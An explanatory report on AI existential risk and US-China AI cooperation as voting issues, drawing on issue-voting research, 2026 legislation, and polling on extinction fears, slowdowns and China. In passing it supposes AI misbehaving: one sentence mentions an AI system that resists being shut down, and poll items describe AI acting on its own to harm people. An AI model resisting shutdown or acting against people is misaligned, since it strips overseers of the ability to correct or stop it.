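# AI existential risk and US-China cooperation as voting issues in the choice of national leaders

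## How a candidate's stance can change a vote

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. The idea entered American election campaigns in 2026. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected politicians, all but three of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). The debate also covers how to treat China, the main rival of the United States in AI, because many people doubt that one country can sensibly limit the technology alone.

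Voters who fear AI may still not consider it when choosing a president or prime minister. Political scientists use the term "issue voting" for choosing a candidate because of the candidate's position on a policy question, and they have argued for more than sixty years about how often it happens.

### Two stances

A candidate may favour slowing the development of more powerful AI on the ground that it might escape control. The clearest American example is a bill announced on 3 September 2026 by Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of mental work. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The announcement, the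 Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives loss of control as the main reason and proposes prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. It includes any system that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which would make existential risk part of the legal definition.

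The other stance is US-China cooperation, meaning agreements or joint work between the two governments, above all on limiting AI dangers. On 23 September 2026, the day before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement with China. In the letter, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for common standards on developing and testing AI, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to check that each side complies. All 17 were Democrats, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), and they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

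A politician can support both limits on AI and cooperation with China. Sanders (2026), in a Substack post, urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and compared it to the arms agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. But a person can also support a deal with China without endorsing a ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi but stopped short of endorsing the ban. Casar acknowledged in the same report that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A voter who shares that objection might like a candidate's support for a treaty but be put off by the same candidate's support for a pause.

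Trump and Vice President JD Vance take the opposing position. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Vance has argued that heavy regulation could give China the advantage, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### Other things people mean by "the AI issue"

Sanders is also an example of how easily separate questions get confused. Earlier in 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced a different bill, to halt construction of new data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors argued a halt would allow time for federal rules on AI, so the bill has some connection with the danger of losing control. But many people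 who dislike data centers have more immediate reasons, such as their electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42% of registered voters called limiting data center construction very important or the most important issue to them. That figure does not measure fear of AI catastrophe, because someone can oppose a data center near their home without objecting to a company training superintelligence elsewhere.

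Stokel-Walker also lists concerns about jobs, children's schooling and neighbourhood surveillance, which people can have without believing that AI may escape human control. These concerns also call for different remedies than the risk of losing control does. For example, a tariff that makes tech companies pay for their own power would do nothing about an AI system that resists being shut down.

Politicians blur the lines between AI issues as much as pollsters do. In August 2026, two Axios reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they backed Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control, and whether they backed a moratorium on data centers. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said a pause was fine "but then what?" and went on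 to discuss energy needs and building permits. The offices of two senators pointed to a bill about data centers' energy costs. A voter could not have learned from these replies what the politicians would do if AI slipped out of control.

### What must be true before an issue moves a vote

The classic account is *The American Voter* (Campbell, Converse and colleagues, 1960), which is based on national surveys by the University of Michigan. In this account, an issue can affect someone's vote only if that person has an opinion on it, cares about it, and sees one candidate or party as closer to their own view.

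On each of 16 issues, only 18% to 36% of the public had an opinion, had some idea what the government was doing and saw a difference between the parties, according to *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (RePass, 1971). Even those figures may be too high. Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and calculated that about half the sample had answered at random. Another 30% had offered no opinion. People seem at least as likely to make up answers on the spot to questions about superintelligence, which many of them will never have discussed with anyone.

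RePass thought earlier researchers had partly misled themselves by asking people to agree or disagree with statements chosen by a political analyst. Answers to such questions don't show whether a concern is settled or a passing reaction. From 1960 the Michigan surveys also let people name the problems that mattered to them. Their answers covered more than 25 issues, each of which concerned a modest group of people, or "issue public". In 1964 the largest issue, racial problems and civil rights, drew 21.3% of responses. A leftover category that covered the atomic bomb, disarmament and the United Nations drew 1.5%, two years after the Cuban missile crisis.

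Most of the evidence about AI depends on the difference between a voter's opinion on an issue and its salience, which is the weight the voter gives it when choosing a candidate. A large majority can favour an AI slowdown while hardly anyone gives it weight when voting. Rating questions can easily overstate salience because they let people call everything important. When Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, asked people in Syracuse, New York, to score the importance of 11 issues, the average respondent called between eight and nine of them salient. Ranking questions are preferable because they make people choose among issues.

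The Syracuse study interviewed 626 people three times before the 1972 presidential election between Richard Nixon and George McGovern, and it used a longer list of conditions. The candidates must actually differ on the issue. The voter must find it salient, hold a steady view on it and know where the candidates stand. The voter must also have formed that view before choosing a candidate, and the vote must agree with it. Meier and Campbell counted how many people met all four conditions on salience, steadiness, accurate knowledge and perceived difference. On the average issue, 21.2% did under a lenient test and 2.7% did under a strict one, which required people to be certain of the candidates' positions and to see them on opposite sides. For Vietnam, the figures were 36.8% and 11.7%.

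The study covered one metropolitan area, in a year that Meier and Campbell considered perhaps the most issue-centred in recent history, and a war in which Americans were dying probably moved more votes than AI would. Still, voting on issues can be fairly common even when any particular issue moves few people. About four in five respondents passed the lenient test on at least one issue, and about one in five passed the strict test on at least one.

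A candidate's stance can change a vote only if the candidates differ, and voters cannot create that difference by themselves. Otterbein and Thompson asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's pause. One answered directly, none embraced it, and about half did not reply. In August 2026, a Democrat who wanted a pause therefore had no likely candidate to support for that reason.

### Agreeing on the goal, disputing the means

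Several of those Democrats spoke up after Coxon's resignation. Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, said on television that AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity. Beeton reports that he also called for federal regulation like that of aviation or nuclear energy. If every candidate says something similar, can the issue still decide a vote?

A candidate's stance can also change a vote by another route, which Stokes (1963) described in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*. He argued that much of politics does not fit the model then in fashion, which placed voters and parties on a line from left to right and had each voter pick the nearest party. He distinguished position issues, on which voters want different things, from valence issues, on which nearly all voters want the same thing and judge who will deliver it. In *Party strategies*, Magyar, Wagner and Zur summarize valence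 in this sense as covering a party's reputation for competence, integrity and unity, and argue that competition over reputation and competition over policy complement each other.

AI risk is both a valence issue and a position issue. Hardly anyone wants humanity to lose control of its machines, so a promise to keep humans in charge is a valence appeal, and the candidate who makes it has to be more believable than rivals. Whether to stop companies from training more powerful systems, if that means less growth or a smaller lead over China, is a position issue. China policy also combines the two, since nearly all American voters want their country safe but they disagree about whether a deal with Xi would make it safer. Meier and Campbell noticed the same pattern with crime in 1972. No candidate could publicly oppose fighting crime, but one could promise to attack its causes and another to give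 the police better tools.

Trump responded in September 2026 by complaining of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). His response means the parties disagree about whether the danger exists, not only about how to address it, so voters can see a difference between them.

The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. A candidate-choice experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned positions, is well suited to studying position issues. It is less informative about whether voters would believe a real politician who promised to keep AI under control.

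### The pull of party

Many voters support the same party election after election. RePass notes that the leading studies of the time treated this loyalty as one of the main bases of the vote, along with feelings about the candidates and very broad questions such as war and prosperity. Specific policies, especially foreign ones, mattered little. Among party supporters outside the South, the correlation between a person's opinion and the party that person preferred was 0.21 for federal aid to education and 0.02 for foreign aid, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

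Party loyalty weakens the effect of a candidate's stance on AI in two ways. A voter may dislike the party's position but stay anyway, or may adopt the position of the party's candidate, so that opinion and vote match even though the opinion didn't influence the vote. Meier and Campbell looked for the second effect by comparing the same people's answers over time. They found that earlier vote intentions predicted later issue preferences better than earlier issue preferences predicted later vote intentions. They were reluctant to conclude that issues did not matter, since most respondents had decided how to vote before the first interview, possibly because of issues. Among those still undecided in September, 55% went on to vote in line with the issue preferences they had held then, 30% voted against them and 15% did not vote. If supporters of an AI slowdown mostly back the candidate who proposes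 one, a single survey therefore cannot show whether their opinion or their choice of candidate came first.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, 1,000 voters are split evenly between a candidate who promises an AI slowdown and a rival who opposes it. Of these voters, 100 consider the issue when choosing, and only 40 of those see a difference between the candidates. Thirty of the 40 don't change their vote because they already supported the slowdown candidate or stick with their party. The other 10 switch from the rival to the slowdown candidate.

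The count goes from 500–500 to 510–490. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so 10 switchers produce a margin of 20 votes, or 2 percentage points. Now let 4 other voters go the opposite way, perhaps because they think a slowdown would hand the lead to China. The count becomes 506–494 and the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. (Had the original 10 been people who would otherwise have stayed at home, they would have added 10 votes to one side and taken none from the other, for about half the effect.)

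A shift of 1.2 points would decide a close election but not change the result of a lopsided one. The calculation does not depend on how many of the 1,000 would tell a pollster that they favour a slowdown, so the shift would be 1.2 points even if 700 did.

### Which vote?

Americans vote for a president every four years, state by state. Each state has a number of electors, and nearly all states give all of them to the candidate who gets the most votes there. A candidate needs a majority of electors to win, so a small shift in votes matters most in the few states where the race is close. In Britain, Canada and Japan, voters elect members of parliament, and the leader a majority in parliament will support becomes prime minister. Most voters there never see the leader's name on a ballot, and the governing party can change prime ministers between elections.

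Every two years, voters elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 members of the Senate, the two chambers of Congress. Americans call this election a midterm when it falls halfway through a president's term, as it did on 3 November 2026. Before the general election, most candidates for Congress or the presidency must win a primary, a vote to choose the party's nominee. Candidates in a party primary all belong to the same party, so voters cannot choose between them by party loyalty, and a candidate's stance on AI can matter more.

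Much of the newest evidence about AI and voting comes from the 2026 congressional races, so it bears only indirectly on the choice of a national leader. Fewer people vote in midterms than in presidential elections, and fewer still vote in primaries. Some voters use a midterm to punish or reward a president who is not on the ballot. The offices also have different powers, especially in dealing with China. The 17 senators could write a letter to Trump, but only a president can sit down with Xi and negotiate. A voter who cares about an agreement therefore has much more reason to consider it when choosing a president than when choosing a member of the House.

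## How American opinion on AI danger has moved since 2023

In April 2023, most Americans did not worry much about AI. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults and adjusted the answers to match the US population. It estimated that in their daily lives, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. More people expected AI to do good (48%) than harm (31%). Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked below an asteroid impact.

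Even so, about 51% of respondents supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25% opposed one, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that some might have given "pseudo-opinions", as Converse's respondents had.

### What the repeated questions show

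Pollsters can get different results because they word their questions differently or draw different samples, so the best evidence of change comes from one pollster repeating the same question. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable data on AI are rare.

YouGov has the most useful series of polls on extinction. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were "very" (19%) or "somewhat" (27%) concerned. In November, YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned in a sample of 1,989. The figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The later samples had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of around 4 points. The 2024 dip was larger than that, so it was probably real, but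 in mid-2025 Americans were no more concerned about extinction than they had been two years earlier.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates have become much less concerned, the national figure is now higher than when the series began, and liberals account for most of the increase.

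Other survey series measure general feelings about AI. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Knight (2026) reports in *Pew survey* that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021. The figure was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults. Almost all of the rise came by June 2025, and the last two points could be chance.

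Other pollsters found more movement in 2025 and early 2026. Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, according to Gallup (2026), which runs its survey with Bentley University. Nearly four in ten now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reported. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their "day-to-day lives", 11 points more than the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew's result may be steadier because it offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026, or because it asks how people feel rather than what they expect AI to do.

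American opinion on AI danger has changed less since 2023 than the headlines of autumn 2026 suggest. Americans have become more pessimistic about AI in general, and liberals have become much more likely to say they fear extinction.

### The surveys of autumn 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it.

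In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% said US companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

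*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than a panel of volunteers.

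That last result is weak evidence of salience, because AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal, not rank them. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that about as many people gave the same rating to protecting workers, and that most also gave it to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy.

It is also unclear whether September's news made more people think AI was moving too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll had already put that share at 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast* (2026). In September, only half of 1,502 registered voters agreed in a poll described by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*. That poll's sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low figure, since it was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI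 industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. The 21-point spread among three pollsters is larger than most of the changes over time that people try to infer from such figures.

Two of AP-NORC's questions bear more directly on the choice of a national leader. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. But when asked which party would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. So neither party had the reputation for competence that would help it on a valence issue.

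### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters have asked similar-sounding questions about human extinction and got very different results. The clearest comparison comes from April 2023, when YouGov and Rethink Priorities ran their surveys within a few weeks of each other, so changes in opinion can explain little of the difference.

| What Americans said in April 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
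| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov, as cited by Rethink Priorities |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
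| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

"Concerned" is the vaguest of these terms. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, a respondent might take it to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly say "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, but would say "no" if asked whether extinction was likely.

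The word "could" makes it even easier to agree, because a person only has to accept that the danger is a real possibility. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in an August 2023 YouGov poll believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 combines "concerned" with "could potentially threaten", so the gap between it and YouGov's 43% in 2025 does not show that fear rose by 30 points.

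Fewer Americans say AI is likely to cause human extinction than say there is a risk of it destroying humanity. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate risk" in a Politico poll that September. The lower figure is a better guide to how many people believe in the danger strongly enough that it might affect their vote. But The Argument's question gave no date, so those respondents could expect extinction within the next president's term or in three centuries. In April 2023, only 9% thought it likely within 10 years.

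Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reported on a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% said AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. The two views can be consistent, since people could do enormous damage with an AI no smarter than they are, but many respondents probably didn't have one consistent future in mind.

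Poll results depend as much on the alternatives offered as on the wording. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, ran on 10 and 11 June, asking 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban, by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

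A campaign for a ban could accurately quote the 63%, and an opponent could accurately quote the 21%. In an election, a ban's appeal would depend on what the other candidate offers instead. A presidential candidate running on Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence might do well against a rival who wanted no rules at all, but would be defending the less popular position against a rival who promised strict standards.

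The institute's forced choices are more informative than most polling on AI because they attach a drawback or an objection to each option. But the institute wrote the options itself, and its "no regulation" option, which made users alone responsible for illegal activity, was a weak alternative. It also drew its sample from volunteers on web panels. Its highest numbers came from statements with no competing option: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Hardly anyone would object to an off switch in principle, and many people tend to agree with any statement put to them.

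### Losing control, misuse and jobs

People who say they fear for humanity's survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI more than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of adults chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many presumably fear both. But loss of control is the main reason Sanders gives for banning superintelligence, and only a third of the public puts it first. A voter who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots might care more about rules on who can use AI than about how quickly companies develop it.

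Far more Americans worry about everyday harms than about extinction. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. In it, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs.

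Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, but mostly other people's. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, about the same as the previous September. But when YouGov asked workers whether they were concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, 35% said yes in both July 2023 and June 2025. That share was unchanged even though YouGov found that the share of all Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

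Rethink Priorities found that in 2023, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry about AI more strongly than expecting it to cause extinction. The researchers suggested that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, and may feel they can do more about losing a job. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press in 2026, held both fears. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his work, but he also brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

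General questions about "concern" are a poor measure of support for an AI slowdown. A candidate who promised to retrain truck drivers could appeal to many of the 52% in Pew's survey without mentioning existential risk.

### Party and age

In 2023, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their fear of AI. In YouGov's polls, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to be concerned about extinction from AI. In Rethink Priorities' survey, an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction.

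Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans. In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The same month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties have also swapped places in their confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). The national figure barely moved, so it does not show these shifts.

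The AI Policy Institute nevertheless called partisan differences "negligible", and it was right about its own questions. The off switch had the support of 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. AP-NORC likewise found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans agree on the goal but differ over how serious the danger is and whether development is going too fast.

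If the growing gap between the parties means that the voters most worried about AI are increasingly Democrats, a Democratic presidential nominee who promises a slowdown will have fewer of them left to win over, although the promise could help in a primary. But slightly more than half of Republicans also think AI is moving too fast, while Trump opposes slowing it down. Some of those Republicans could in principle vote for the Democrat if they care enough about the issue.

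Pollsters disagree about whether younger or older Americans are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Most other pollsters have found the reverse. AP-NORC reported more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and older. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), which uses Pew's surveys, reports that young adults' concern has continued to climb. Gallup also found that attitudes toward AI had cooled most among the young.

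The institute's result looks like the outlier. Its respondents were volunteers, with only 200 to 400 in each age group, and it covered likely voters while the others covered all adults. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that younger people thought extinction more likely, though the oldest group gave the most support to a pause. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so if fear of AI is concentrated among the young, surveys of all adults will overstate how common it is among voters.

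### What may have moved opinion

Americans use AI more than they did in 2023, and people who use it tend to like it more than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a good effect on the country and 29% expected a bad one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a good effect and 54% a bad one. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who dislike AI may avoid it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that the public's opinion of AI was getting worse even though use was rising.

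Familiarity with AI may increase fear of the worst outcomes. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. People who use AI every day might find it both more useful and more alarming than others do.

Annenberg's surveys suggest that growing opposition to data centers does not explain the change in opinion on AI. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that the share of likely voters who opposed having a data center in or near their community rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. Their opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, but the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 40%, a change small enough to be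 due to chance.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune. Quinnipiac introduced its poll results that month by referring to recent warnings about "rogue AI agents". Answers to the one general question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after these events changed little. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in September. The events may still have contributed to the high levels of concern that pollsters found in September.

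Americans also wanted caution well before the executives asked for it. In May 2025, 77% preferred that companies develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In October 2025, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for such limits. In December, eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development over rapid advancement, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) for Fox News.

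The executives may not be very persuasive. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people might take a warning more seriously from someone who would lose money by slowing down. About half of the Politico poll's respondents thought such leaders believed what they were saying.

None of these surveys can separate the effects of personal use, incidents and warnings. Annenberg's comes closest because it followed the same people, but it finished on 19 July and recorded only how much they had heard about AI, not what they had heard. Researchers could learn more by showing a warning or an account of an incident to a randomly chosen half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers. They would also need to interview people again some weeks later, because a fear that fades within a month is unlikely to affect a presidential election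 two years away.

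## What voters want done about China

Most polls about slowing AI do not mention China, but a president considering a slowdown would have to take China into account, because Chinese companies would carry on unless their own government limited them too. Voters' support for such a president would depend partly on how they feel about dealing with China and partly on how much they would mind if China took the lead in AI.

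### Warmer feelings, from a low point

Americans still dislike China, but less than they did two years ago. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, regularly asks them to rate their feelings toward China from 0 to 100. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports an average of 39 in July 2026, up from 26 in 2024 and the highest since 2020. Republicans' average rose from 20 to 31 and Democrats' from 29 to 45. The share of Americans who would send troops if China invaded Taiwan fell from 52% in 2021 to 38%.

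When the Council asked people in 2026 to choose between two policies, 57% wanted "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and 40% wanted to limit the growth of its power. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) had found a majority for cooperation a year earlier, but the shift towards cooperation came from Democrats and independents, and Republicans still preferred to limit China. More Republicans now favour cooperation, although the party is divided. Among Republicans who do not identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 57% choose cooperation, while 63% of MAGA Republicans want to limit China. MAGA supporters make up 61% of Republicans, so at most about 45% of the party favours cooperation.

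Other pollsters have found the same trend. In March 2026, 27% of Americans had a favourable opinion of China, nearly double the share in 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The rise was greatest among Democrats and younger adults (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). More than a third of voters called China an enemy in 2023, and that share fell by 7 points over the next two years, according to Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank.

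None of this shows that Americans want an agreement on AI. Someone can favour more trade with China without wanting to share information about the most powerful AI systems. Support for engagement also doesn't give voters an obvious reason to reject Trump's party. As Kafura points out, the public has moved in the same direction as Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and invited him to Washington.

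EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* describes a later survey, which the Chicago Council and another think tank, the Brookings Institution, commissioned between 25 September and 5 October 2026. Supporters of both parties called avoiding military conflict a very important goal. Most Democrats said the same of cooperating on shared problems such as climate change and arms control. Republicans wanted the United States to remain stronger than China and were uncomfortable with China catching up.

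Arms control is the closest of these goals to an AI agreement. A candidate might win more Republican support by presenting an AI agreement as a way to prevent war than as cooperation with China, but the survey didn't test that.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Trump said in July 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026). Few Americans agree that their country is ahead. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that in June, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered the two about equal, and a third were unsure. Even among Republicans, 30% put China ahead and 17% the United States.

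This fits a more general pessimism. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think China's overall power now equals or exceeds America's.

A warning that the US could lose its lead in AI may not work as intended on voters who believe China is already ahead. They might want American companies to speed up and catch it, but they might also favor an agreement because it would hold China back.

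Americans are also divided over how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% gave it little or no importance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports a similar result from AP-NORC, with slightly under half considering competition with China highly important.

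Republicans (54%) were much more likely than Democrats (34%) to tell Pew that leading was highly important. The difference by age was even larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30. Because older Americans vote at higher rates, voters probably care more about leading than surveys of all adults suggest.

### The arguments for and against restraint

The argument for restraint is that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, because the system threatens that country as much as any other. Racing also makes an accident more likely. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes how competition among companies and states rewards speed over caution, and how governments may weaken safeguards to attract investment. On this view, it is prudent to give up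 some speed, and perhaps the lead, for time to learn how to control the technology.

Opponents reply that an American limit would not remove the danger, because China could continue and build the same uncontrollable system a little later. If the system were controllable, China would gain the military and economic power that the United States had given up. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation puts the American lead at risk, as Swartz (2026) notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Sceptics of regulation also argue that a delay would do harm at home, for example by slowing drug discovery.

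A reasonable person could take either side, depending on how likely they think loss of control is and how far behind they think China is. Opponents' main objection applies much less to a limit that binds both countries, if each can check whether the other is complying.

### Would voters risk falling behind?

Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation, and asked them about both the danger of AI and the AI race with China. Sixty-three per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune. That figure combines 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

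In the same poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Kamala Harris's 2024 voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Donald Trump's were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Sixty per cent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris's, and equal shares of both were "almost certain". The two groups differed more over whether to pause.

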